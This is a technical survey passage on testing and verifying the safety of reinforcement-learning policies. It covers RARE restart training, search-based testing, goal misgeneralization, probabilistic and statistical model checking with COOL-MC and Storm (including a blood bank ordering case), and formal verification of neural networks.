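Evaluating by ordinary return reduced the variance between cells by up to about 40% compared with DQN, most clearly on Maze, and slightly raised the average return. Gros and colleagues also tried evaluating by success probability while still training the agent on the +100 and −50 rewards. The designer can thus use the true objective to direct practice even when it is too sparse to serve as the reward. The effect on success probability varied.

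| Algorithm and task | Average over all cells | Difficult regions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN on Maze and River | Higher | Higher, mostly by a larger margin |
| DQN on Barto-big | No improvement | Not examined |
| Dueling DQN on Maze | About the same | Clearly higher |
| A2C on Barto-big | Much higher | Not examined |
| A2C on River | About the same | Not examined |
| DQN on a MiniGrid task | Higher | Higher, by a larger margin |
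| Dueling DQN on the MiniGrid task | Slightly lower with new starting positions, higher with new replay weights | Higher, especially with new replay weights |

The MiniGrid task involved six obstacles that moved at random, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle or wall.

Gros and colleagues trained each agent several times and reported the best result, so the table shows what the methods can achieve rather than what a single training run is likely to produce. The methods also need many starting states spread across the map. If every episode starts on the same line, the evaluation never tests the dead ends separately.

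### RARE

Gros and colleagues developed RARE, published in 2025, to remove that restriction. During training, the program saves states the agent has visited and can later restart an episode from one of them. It is more likely to choose states that the agent has rarely seen, or where the network's value estimate differs from the value implied by the reward and the estimate for the next state. A car that would otherwise always begin on the starting line can therefore practise getting out of a dead end many times in a row.

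Like the earlier algorithm Go-Explore, RARE restarts the agent from saved states. Go-Explore chooses the states that the agent has visited least often, while RARE concentrates on those with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible performance and the agent's current performance.

The regret matters on a map like Maze, where some risks are unavoidable. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time from a narrow alley and 70% from a corner, but the best possible rates are 60% and 95%. Without the regret, the alley has a weight of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the corner 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the agent practises more in the alley, where it can't improve. With the regret, the weights are 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so it practises more in the corner. In an experiment on a map with such an alley, Gros and colleagues found that the agent practised there too much without the regret. Including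 the regret raised both the return and the success probability.

Nobody knows the best possible performance in advance, so RARE estimates it using the best result from earlier evaluations of nearby states. If there are none, it assumes that the agent could succeed every time. The estimate can be too low where the agent has always done badly. If the agent's best success rate in a region is 10%, and it still succeeds 10% of the time, the estimated regret is 0 even if a better driver would succeed 90% of the time. The constant of 0.2 ensures that some practice continues there.

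On one Racetrack map where the car starts in the lower right corner, the probabilities of reaching the goal were:

| Training method | Success probability |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.50 |
| Go-Explore | 0.65 |
| RARE | 0.74 |

RARE also did better than the other methods on two difficult maps, and about as well as DQN on an easier one. In a MiniGrid task with moving obstacles and a door, DQN never found the goal during training. Go-Explore found it, but RARE reached it more reliably.

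Even with RARE, the car on the first map fails to finish about a quarter of its runs. Some of these failures may be timeouts, so its crash probability could be as high as 26% or much lower. In the main experiments, Gros and colleagues estimated each agent's success probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, but that margin doesn't account for differences between training runs. Their averages also exclude every agent that never reached the goal, so a designer who trains one agent may get a much worse result.

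RARE sends the agent back to places where it performs badly, so the agent may crash many times during training. This is acceptable in a simulator, which can also restore a saved state exactly. On a real robot, each restart would require another policy to drive the robot back to the chosen place.

In his bachelor's thesis, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) adapted RARE to simulated robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. He combined it with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks with hazards. In a task where the robot had to drive in circles, RARE often raised the probability of survival or reduced the variation in performance. The benefit was clearest with the benchmark's original dense reward. Scherer describes the results for a second task, reaching goals, as preliminary.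 The size of the improvement depended on the robot, the task and the density of the reward.

### Testing at the edge of an accident

Simulated runs from ordinary starting states seldom reach the situations in which an agent is most likely to fail. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) therefore deliberately place agents in such situations. They tested agents that had learned to play Super Mario Bros., a video game whose hazards include pits and enemies.

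Their program first looks for one way to complete the level. It tries actions one after another, and whenever Mario dies, it goes back and tries something else. The points where it had to turn back are close to danger. In these boundary states, the player can still survive, but some action may lead to a state where death is certain whatever the player does. Testing an agent once death is certain would be useless, since even a perfect player would fail.

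If actions have random outcomes, the program has to repeat each action to see what can happen. To have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time, it must try every action 22 times in every state the search visits. Rarer outcomes take far more trials, so the search can overlook rare hazards.

The program then replays the moves that lead to a boundary state and hands control to the agent. In other tests, it hands over control a few moves earlier or later along the successful path, or after trying each possible combination of the last few moves before the boundary. If the agent has two possible actions, for example, varying the last three moves gives eight tests for each boundary state. Because the game and the agent may behave randomly, the program runs each test several times and counts how often the agent dies.

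This failure rate differs from the agent's accident rate in normal play, which also depends on how often the agent reaches the tested states. If an agent dies in half of the tests at one boundary state but reaches that state in only 1% of its games, this weakness causes a death in 0.5% of games. The tests are better suited to finding faults, comparing agents, and showing what might happen if an unexpected event put the agent in such a state.

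*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) uses the tests to improve the agent. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines successful runs to find many different ways to complete the task. When the agent fails a test, the program selects examples of safe behaviour near the failure and trains the agent on them. It then repeats the tests and, if necessary, the training.

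Repair that concentrated on the states where agents had failed safety tests fixed most of the unsafe behaviour those tests had found in Super Mario Bros. and in difficult grid worlds. Training for longer without the repair did not make the policies safer, which suggests that the agents needed different experience rather than more training. Because the repair concentrates on these failures, passing the same tests afterwards is weak evidence about how an agent behaves in other states.

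### When the hazard moves

A success probability applies to one policy in one environment. If someone moves the lava, the induced Markov chain changes, and the old estimate no longer applies.

In the lava grid, one policy might detect the lava and walk around it, while another might follow a fixed list of moves that happened to work. Both make the same moves on the training map, so they have the same Markov chain and return. No reward that depends only on the states and actions of these runs can give the first policy a higher return than the second. A larger penalty for lava wouldn't change this, because neither policy enters it. Which policy the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm.

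Giving the agent more information doesn't necessarily teach it to react when a wall moves. In the 2020 Racetrack experiments, Gros and colleagues gave the network 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. A policy that uses the wall distances could react to a moved wall. But on a single map, the position and velocity determine all the other inputs, so the network can drive well without using the distances.

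In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a map with lava between the start and the goal, then tested them on maps where the edge of the lava had shifted by one tile. Both algorithms they tried solved the original map but did badly on the changed ones. The agents received a penalty for lava during training, so a missing penalty wasn't the cause.

Training on several maps makes a fixed list of moves less successful, but a few maps may not be enough to keep an agent safe on new ones. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, agents that performed perfectly on their training maps could still enter lava on unfamiliar maps. In simple grids, these failures became much less common when the agent averaged the estimates of several networks or used a classifier to block dangerous actions. Similar methods did not significantly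 reduce deaths in CoinRun, a more complex platform game.

CoinRun also provides the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the original game, where the coin is always at the end of the level, and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to react to obstacles because their layout varied during training, but getting the coin and running to the end had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

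The results with the moved lava and the moved coin have the same explanation. An agent has a reason to respond to something only if ignoring it sometimes lowers the return. In the MiniGrid task of Gros and colleagues, the obstacles started in random places and kept moving, so no fixed path worked every time. The walls never moved, so the agent could have memorised them.

Even when training includes changed maps, rare ones have little influence on the average return. If the lava is in a different place on one map in a thousand, an agent that always follows the usual path and falls in on that map still succeeds 99.9% of the time. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose minimising the largest regret on any map instead. The usual path then scores as badly as possible, because its regret on the changed map is 1. They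 prove that goal misgeneralization can persist when training nearly maximises the average return, but not when it nearly minimises the largest regret. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly chosen maps, but did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

This approach still covers only the maps that the training program can generate. Suppose a network has one input for each type of tile, which is 1 if that tile lies ahead and 0 otherwise, and the training maps contain lava but no water. The water input is then 0 throughout training. Each update to a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights on the water input keep their random initial values. When the robot first encounters water, the effect of that input on its decision depends on those random values.

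## How is a policy's probability of reaching a hazard calculated?

If the environment's transition probabilities are specified, a program can calculate a finished policy's probability of reaching a hazard without simulating any episodes. This method, called probabilistic model checking, becomes impractical when the policy can reach too many states. Testers can then estimate the probability from simulated episodes, with a known margin of error, although these can easily miss a rare accident.

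### From a policy to a set of equations

The program first builds the policy's induced Markov chain. It gives the initial state to the policy network, reads the chosen action and adds only the states that action can lead to, along with their probabilities. It repeats this for each added state until it finds no new ones.

Each state s in the chain has an unknown x_s, the probability that a run from s eventually reaches a hazard. This is 1 if s is itself a hazard and 0 if no path in the chain leads from s to one. For every other state,

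$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

where P(s,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. This gives one linear equation per state.

Suppose that on a tile beside the lava, the policy's action makes the robot fall in with probability 0.1, stay where it is with probability 0.2 and escape for good with probability 0.7. The equation for that tile is

$$x = 0.1 + 0.2x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.125$$

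The risk from this tile is 0.125, higher than the 0.1 risk on a single attempt, because the robot sometimes has to try again. If the robot moves from another tile to this one with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches safety, the other tile's risk is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05.

The program has to find the states with probability 0 before it solves the equations. If the robot stands still forever on a safe tile, the equation for that tile is x = x, which is true for any number. A search of the chain shows that no path leads from there to lava, so the correct value is 0.

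To calculate the probability of reaching a hazard within a fixed number of steps, the program sets the probability to 1 in hazard states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the equations once per step. For the tile beside the lava, this gives a probability of 0.1 within one step, 0.12 within two and 0.124 within three.

Users usually write their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to operators such as "eventually" (F) and "until" (U).

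| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P=? [F lava] | What is the probability of eventually reaching lava? |
| P=? [F≤200 lava] | What is the probability of reaching lava within 200 steps? |
| P≤0.05 [F≤200 lava] | Is that probability at most 5%? |
| P=? [¬lava U goal] | What is the probability of reaching the goal without entering lava first? |

### COOL-MC and Storm

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a program of the same name that calculates this probability for neural-network policies. (Dennis Gross is not the Timo Gros who led the Racetrack experiments.) The user supplies a trained policy, a PCTL query and an MDP written in the PRISM language, in which each rule lists an action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. COOL-MC builds the Markov chain that the policy induces in the MDP and passes it to the model checker Storm, which returns a probability or a yes-or-no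 answer. COOL-MC can also train the policy, either in the same MDP or in a separate simulator.

COOL-MC needs only the action the network chooses in each state, so the network can have any size or architecture. However, the policy must not have a memory, and the states and actions must be discrete.

In Frozen Lake, one of the test tasks, an agent crosses slippery ice and is rewarded only for reaching a Frisbee. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, the policy's probability of falling into the water was 0.18. On the benchmark's standard map, the highest possible probability of reaching the Frisbee is 14/17, or about 0.82, so the agent had probably learned an optimal policy, whose remaining risk comes from the ice.

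COOL-MC's original version checks only one action per state. If a policy assigns probabilities to several actions, it takes the most probable one. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action with a probability above zero, weighted by that probability as in the earlier coin-toss example:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

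Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′.

In a version of the climbing game Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 when they checked only the policy's most probable actions, and 1 when they checked the policy as trained, with all its actions. The query had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each level could add up to certainty. In two other games, both methods gave the same answer, but including all actions enlarged the chain in every game. For a game with two moving obstacles, it grew from 625 to 15,625 states, and the calculation took 22 minutes instead of 1.5 seconds.

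### State-space explosion

The number of states is the main limit on the method. Gross and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance task with one agent and two obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, each of the three can be on any of 100 tiles, so there are 100³ (one million) combinations. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million. This rapid growth is called state-space explosion.

Building only the part that the policy can reach helps to a varying degree, as their results on a laptop with 8 GB of memory show:

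| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions in the chain | Storm completed the check of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | Yes |
| James Bond video game | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3.2 million | 1.1 million | Yes |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million | 1.00 million | 119 million | 29 million | Yes |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 212 million | 52 million | Yes |
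| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 360 million | 89 million | No |

In the taxi task, fixing the policy removed 97% of the states. In collision avoidance, fixing the policy removed only about 7% of the states, because the obstacles keep moving whatever the agent does, but it removed three quarters of the transitions, since each state now had one action instead of several. This made the 10 × 10 grid feasible, whereas Storm had run out of memory on the full MDP.

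Building the chain took most of the time. For the 11 × 11 grid, it took 65 minutes, and Storm then took about five minutes to calculate the answer.

### A blood bank's orders

The 2026 paper *COOL-MC* by Gross applies the method to a larger decision problem. Platelets for transfusion keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away, and one that orders too few may run out. The MDP represents a regional blood bank in the Netherlands where demand is about 144 platelet pools a week. Each unit in the model stands for four pools, to keep the model small.

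A state records the weekday, the stock in each of five age groups, the pending order and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. On weekdays the agent orders between 0 and 30 units, as long as the total stock doesn't exceed 30, and the order arrives the next morning. It can't order at weekends. Demand is random and averages 8 units on Wednesdays and 1.75 on Saturdays. The blood bank uses its oldest platelets first. The agent receives a penalty of 5 for each missing unit and 1 for each expired unit.

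The state variables have about 12 billion combinations, of which 1,684,220 can occur in the full MDP. Gross trained a policy with PPO for 25,000 episodes. The Markov chain that COOL-MC built to calculate the policy's stockout risk had only 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions.

| Event within 200 steps | Probability under the trained policy | Probability under an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| The stock is empty | 2.9% | About 3 in 10 billion |
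| The stock is full | 1.05% | 0 |

Each day has two steps, so 200 steps cover 100 days. If the stockout risk stays roughly constant, it adds up to about 10% over a year.

The optimal figures come from checking the full MDP, which was still small enough for Storm. They show that the trained policy's stockout risk is almost entirely avoidable. Training may still have minimised its penalties, because a policy that only has to avoid stockouts can order generously and let platelets expire.

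Gross also calculated the probability that the stock runs out without first falling below five units. It was 1.5%, about half the total probability of a stockout, so many stockouts would come without a low-stock warning. In the other half, the stock was below five units at some point before it ran out. Gross concludes that these stockouts follow a gradual decline that gives staff time to react, but in some of them the stock may have recovered from an early dip and then run out suddenly weeks later.

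The result also depends on how "empty" is defined. The model applies the day's demand and the next morning's delivery in the same step. If demand uses up the entire stock on a Wednesday but an order is due on Thursday morning, the new state contains fresh platelets and doesn't count as empty, even if patients went without on Wednesday. Storm's figure of 2.9% is correct for the "empty" label, but the label misses some shortages that a hospital would care about, so the probability of unmet demand could be well above 2.9%.

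### Which inputs and neurons matter for safety

A hazard probability doesn't explain why a policy is safe or unsafe. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) looks for the inputs that affect the probability by disconnecting them one at a time. The method sets all the weights from one input to zero, rebuilds the chain and repeats the query. In a collision-avoidance task, disconnecting one position input lowered the probability of avoiding collisions for 100 steps from 0.68 to 0.25. In the taxi task, disconnecting one coordinate of the passenger's location had no effect on the probability of completing two jobs.

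Rebuilding the chain is essential because a policy with a missing input may enter states that the original never visited. For the blood bank, Gross found that disconnecting the freshest age group raised the risk of a stockout from 2.9% to about 33%, and disconnecting the second-freshest raised it to about 29%. Disconnecting an age group sets its weights to zero, which has the same effect as always giving the network a stock of zero for that group. The test therefore shows how the existing network responds to false information, and a network trained without the input might perform well.

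In a second test, Gross changed every order of 14 units to 6. This affected 11.8% of the states in the chain but lowered the stockout probability only from 2.9% to 2.87%. He infers that the policy places these orders when it has plenty of stock. Another possible reason is that the policy rarely visits those states, since 11.8% of the states could account for a much smaller share of days.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) combines pruning with a ranking of the inputs in each state. The ranking is based on how often the chosen action changes when one input's values are shuffled across states. The same input ranked first in 93.4% of states, and disconnecting it caused the largest fall in the survival probability.

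*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) studies individual neurons by recording the network's activity in each state that Storm associates with a safety property. It then calculates how strongly each pair of neurons is correlated and ranks the neurons with PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. A neuron ranks highly if its activity correlates with that of other high-ranking neurons. The ranking can suggest which neurons to examine, but a correlation doesn't show that a neuron makes the policy safe. Disconnecting the neuron and checking the policy again would be a more direct test.

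### Estimating the probability from runs

When the chain is too large to build, a tester can simulate runs of the policy instead. At each step, the program uses the policy network to choose an action, then draws the next state at random according to the model's transition probabilities. The estimated probability is the share of runs that end in a hazard. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for neural-network policies, and the Racetrack heatmaps and evaluation stages in the previous section use it.

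As before, the tester chooses a margin of error ε and a limit κ on the chance of exceeding it. If q is the true probability and q′ the estimate, Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, writes the condition for stopping as P(|q′ − q| > ε) < κ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. For n independent runs, each counted as 1 if it reaches the hazard and 0 if it doesn't,

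$$P(|q' - q| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to κ and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, n is ln(40)/0.005, or about 740 runs. For an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, it is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Raising the confidence adds far fewer runs, because κ appears only inside the logarithm.

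The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a task with a billion states needs no more runs than one with a hundred. But the permitted error has to be small enough to answer the question. With 740 runs, an estimate of 2.9% for the blood bank would be compatible with a true risk of up to 7.9%. Showing that the risk is below 5% would require reducing the error to about 2 percentage points, which would take about 4,600 runs.

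Separate estimates for many starting states also need more runs per state if they must all be right together. With 1,000 starting tiles and a 5% chance (κ) that each estimate misses its margin of error, about 50 estimates could miss. Dividing κ by 1,000 limits the chance of any miss to 5%. For a margin of 0.05, this raises the number of runs per tile from 740 to about 2,100.

### Rare hazards

The formula is impractical for very small risks. To estimate a probability near one in a million, ε would have to be smaller than that, and n would exceed a trillion. Testers can use a cheaper argument if they only need an upper bound and no test run fails. If the true risk is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

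$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. If one of the runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million runs instead.

Rare-event methods reduce the number of simulation runs needed by steering the simulation towards the hazard. Importance sampling makes dangerous outcomes more frequent and gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. Importance splitting divides the path to the hazard into levels, such as a robot coming within five tiles of the lava, then four, and so on. The program saves the runs that reach one level and starts many new runs from there. If there are six levels and the probability of reaching each from the one before is 0.1, the overall probability is 0.1⁶, or one in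 a million, but the program only has to estimate six probabilities of 0.1. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites work by Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards that adapted importance splitting to statistical model checking.

This works best when danger builds up gradually. If a robot can fall from an ordinary tile in a single one-in-a-million slip, there are no intermediate levels. Importance sampling could still help, but only if the tester already knows which slip to make more frequent.

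### Choosing between the two

| | Probabilistic model checking | Deep statistical model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The probability itself, apart from numerical error | An estimate with a margin and a confidence level |
| Requirement | All transition probabilities along the policy's possible paths | A way to simulate the environment |
| Main limit | Number of reachable states | Number and length of runs |
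| Rare hazards | No extra runs needed | About 3/p clean runs to establish a bound p |
| Unlimited time | Possible | Only if the runs are certain to end |

The statistical method needs only a simulator in principle, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the existing implementation requires a formal model that a program can execute. With such a model, a tester can often use both the exact and statistical methods. Checking a smaller version of the task exactly can reveal the lowest achievable risk, while simulation shows how the policy performs at full size. Hartmanns and Klauck, in *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, note that methods for verifying an MDP also produce a strategy as a side effect of calculating the best probability or reward.

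### When the model is uncertain

Both methods certify the policy only in the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the model assumes, neither an exact calculation nor a billion simulated runs will reveal it. Gross and colleagues' tool, COOL-MC, lets users train a policy in one environment and verify it in another, but doesn't check that the two agree. The blood bank model caps daily demand at 20 units, although under the full Poisson distribution demand would exceed 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. Leaving out those days hardly matters for a risk of 2.9%, but it could matter for a claim that a risk is one in a million.

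Models built from observed behaviour have sampling errors as well. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues trained an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with a moving adversary, then built a chain from 100 more episodes. They used the PRISM model checker to calculate the probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps. The chain's states recorded only the agent's location, but the chance of a collision also depends on the adversary's location. The result was exact for the chain, but the chain only approximated the game.

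If the designer knows roughly how uncertain the probabilities are, the model can contain intervals instead of single numbers. On the tile beside the lava, the probability of falling might be between 0.08 and 0.12, of staying between 0.1 and 0.3, and of escaping between 0.6 and 0.8. The model checker then calculates the worst case, in which the equation for each state becomes

$$x_s = \max_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,x_{s'}$$

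where p ranges over all the probability distributions that fit the intervals. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the best case. In the worst case here, the robot falls with probability 0.12, escapes with 0.6 and stays with the remaining 0.28, so x = 0.12/0.72, or about 16.7%. In the best case, the three probabilities are 0.08, 0.8 and 0.12, and x is about 9.1%. The true risk must lie between these two figures if the intervals are correct.

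A small uncertainty in the risk per step can become large over a long run. If the risk per step is between 0.01% and 0.02%, the risk over 1,000 steps is between 9.5% and 18%. Narrow intervals take a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one transition probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 trials of the same action in the same state.

Intervals can also represent uncertainty about the policy's choices. Gross and Spieker describe how Bacci and Parker (2022) use them for environments with continuous states, where a program has to group similar states. If a policy chooses an action with probability 0.6 in one part of a group and 0.7 in another, the interval from 0.6 to 0.7 covers both. COOL-MC offers a simpler version for imprecise sensors. If a taxi can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC allows every action the policy would choose at any of them,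 and Storm calculates the highest and lowest risk.

An interval doesn't help if the model leaves out a transition. If the designer didn't know that a floor tile could break, the model gives that event a probability of 0, and the worst case doesn't include it.

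## How are a neural network's individual decisions verified?

Step-wise verification needs no transition probabilities, because it examines the policy network without its environment. The tester specifies a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. A program then determines whether any input in X produces an output in Y:

$$\text{violation} \iff \exists\, x \in X \text{ such that } f(x) \in Y$$

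where f is the network. If no such input exists, the network makes no forbidden decision anywhere in X, including at inputs that no test would have tried. Some authors list the permitted outputs instead, which is equivalent, because every output is either permitted or forbidden. The annual competition for verification programs uses forbidden outputs, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

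Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example for a robot with five laser distance sensors. The front reading lies between 0 and 0.05, a distance at which the robot could hit the obstacle at full speed. The readings on either side of it lie between 0.03 and 0.08, the outermost two between 0.95 and 1, and the goal can be anywhere. These ranges allow for sensor noise and small differences in position. The forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" has the highest score. (Their formula is stricter and requires forward to score below both left and right. It would therefore count a violation if the robot turned left but forward came second.)

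### Splitting each neuron into two cases

A made-up network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose an obstacle is 20 cm ahead and the sensor's error is at most 10 cm, so the reading x is between 10 and 30. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x - 20), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x - 25)$$

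The score for going forward is h₁ − 2h₂, and the score for turning is always 6. The output is forbidden if forward scores 6 or more. (A useful policy would also go forward when the way is clear, which this one never does.)

A ReLU is linear on each side of its threshold. Once a solver fixes each neuron as on or off, the whole network is linear, and the solver can calculate the highest forward score exactly.

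| h₁ | h₂ | Readings | Forward score | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 to 20 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 20 to 25 | x − 20 | 5 |
| On | On | 25 to 30 | 30 − x | 5 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

Forward never scores more than 5, so the robot turns at every reading in the range. If turning scored only 4, the solver would find a counterexample, such as a reading of 25.

Each neuron has two cases, so n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for a solver to try. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, starts with values that may break the rule connecting a neuron's input and output. It repairs them one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. Marabou extends Reluplex.

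### Bounding the output

A faster approach calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Interval bounds do this one layer at a time. For readings between 10 and 30, h₁ is between 0 and 10 and h₂ is between 0 and 5, so the forward score is at most 10 − 2 × 0 = 10. That is above 6, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 10, which requires a reading of 30, with h₂ = 0, which requires a reading of 25 or less.

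Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between 10 and 30, h₁ never rises above the straight line (x − 10)/2. Since h₂ counts negatively, the program needs a line that h₂ never falls below, and α(x − 25) is such a line for any α between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$\text{forward} \le \frac{x-10}{2} - 2\alpha\,(x-25)$$

With α = 0, the right-hand side still reaches 10 at x = 30. With α = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 7.5 for every reading, the lowest bound any α gives. This bound would prove the property if turning scored 8, but not if it scored 6.

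α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2025 competition, relies heavily on choosing such slopes well. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it optimises its bounds by gradient ascent and runs the calculations on graphics processors.

### Splitting when the bounds are inconclusive

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. When the bounds are inconclusive, the program divides the problem into smaller ones and calculates new bounds for each. In the example, it can split on whether h₁ is on. For readings up to 20, both neurons are off and forward scores 0. For readings from 20 to 30, h₁ is exactly x − 20, and choosing α = 1/2 gives

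$$\text{forward} \le (x - 20) - (x - 25) = 5$$

Both bounds are below 6, which completes the proof after one split.

A program can also prove the same property by repeatedly halving the input range and using only interval bounds, but this takes six pieces instead of two. In a network with many inputs, assuming that a neuron is on restricts a weighted combination of inputs rather than any single one. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to its technique for including these restrictions in the linear bounds.

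### Soundness, completeness and worst cases

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if the property is true whenever the verifier confirms it, and complete if the verifier confirms every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, since they failed to confirm a true property in the example. Case-splitting is sound and complete if the arithmetic is exact, and so is branch-and-bound on ReLU networks if it can keep splitting as long as necessary. A program that samples many inputs and declares the network safe if none fails is complete but unsound.

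A complete verifier can take extremely long, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every network would also give a fast method for a large class of difficult search problems, and nobody knows of one. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron

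$$\max(0,\ c - a - b)$$

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a term such as a − max(0, 2a − 1) for each variable, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the forbidden output is a total of 0 across all these terms. An input that produces it is then a solution to the puzzle, and proving that no such input exists means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

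Trained networks are often easier to verify than this worst case. Many neurons stay on, or stay off, for every input in X, so the program never has to split them.

The puzzles also help find faults in the verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles with known answers. Another benchmark contains networks with counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary search methods, so a verifier that classifies one of these networks as safe probably has a bug. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

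### From ACAS Xu to current solvers

The best-known early test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs. The output with the lowest score becomes the advice. One property from the original Reluplex tests is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

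The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts at solving them took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare current verification programs on ACAS Xu and on three reinforcement learning tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and performing an aircraft manoeuvre called Dubins rejoin. The properties concern robustness to sensor noise. Many programs perform similarly on ACAS Xu, but their running times diverge on the other tasks. Programs based on bounds consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scale particularly well. The survey still recommends exact solvers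 for debugging because they return concrete counterexamples.

All the networks in that comparison were fully connected ReLU networks that chose from a short list of actions, so the comparison shows little about policies that take camera images as input or use transformers, the architecture behind language models. Transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so splitting ReLUs isn't enough to verify them. The competition includes two image-recognition transformers, but their designers limited them to two and three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify.

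### Mapping the failing region

Preimage enumeration finds every input in the set that leads to a forbidden output, whereas a single counterexample doesn't show how much of the set is affected. If turning scored 4 in the example, forward would win at every reading from 24 to 26 cm, and this range would be the preimage of the forbidden outputs. Branch-and-bound can find the preimage by sorting pieces of the input set into those that fail everywhere, those that never fail, and those that need further splitting. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

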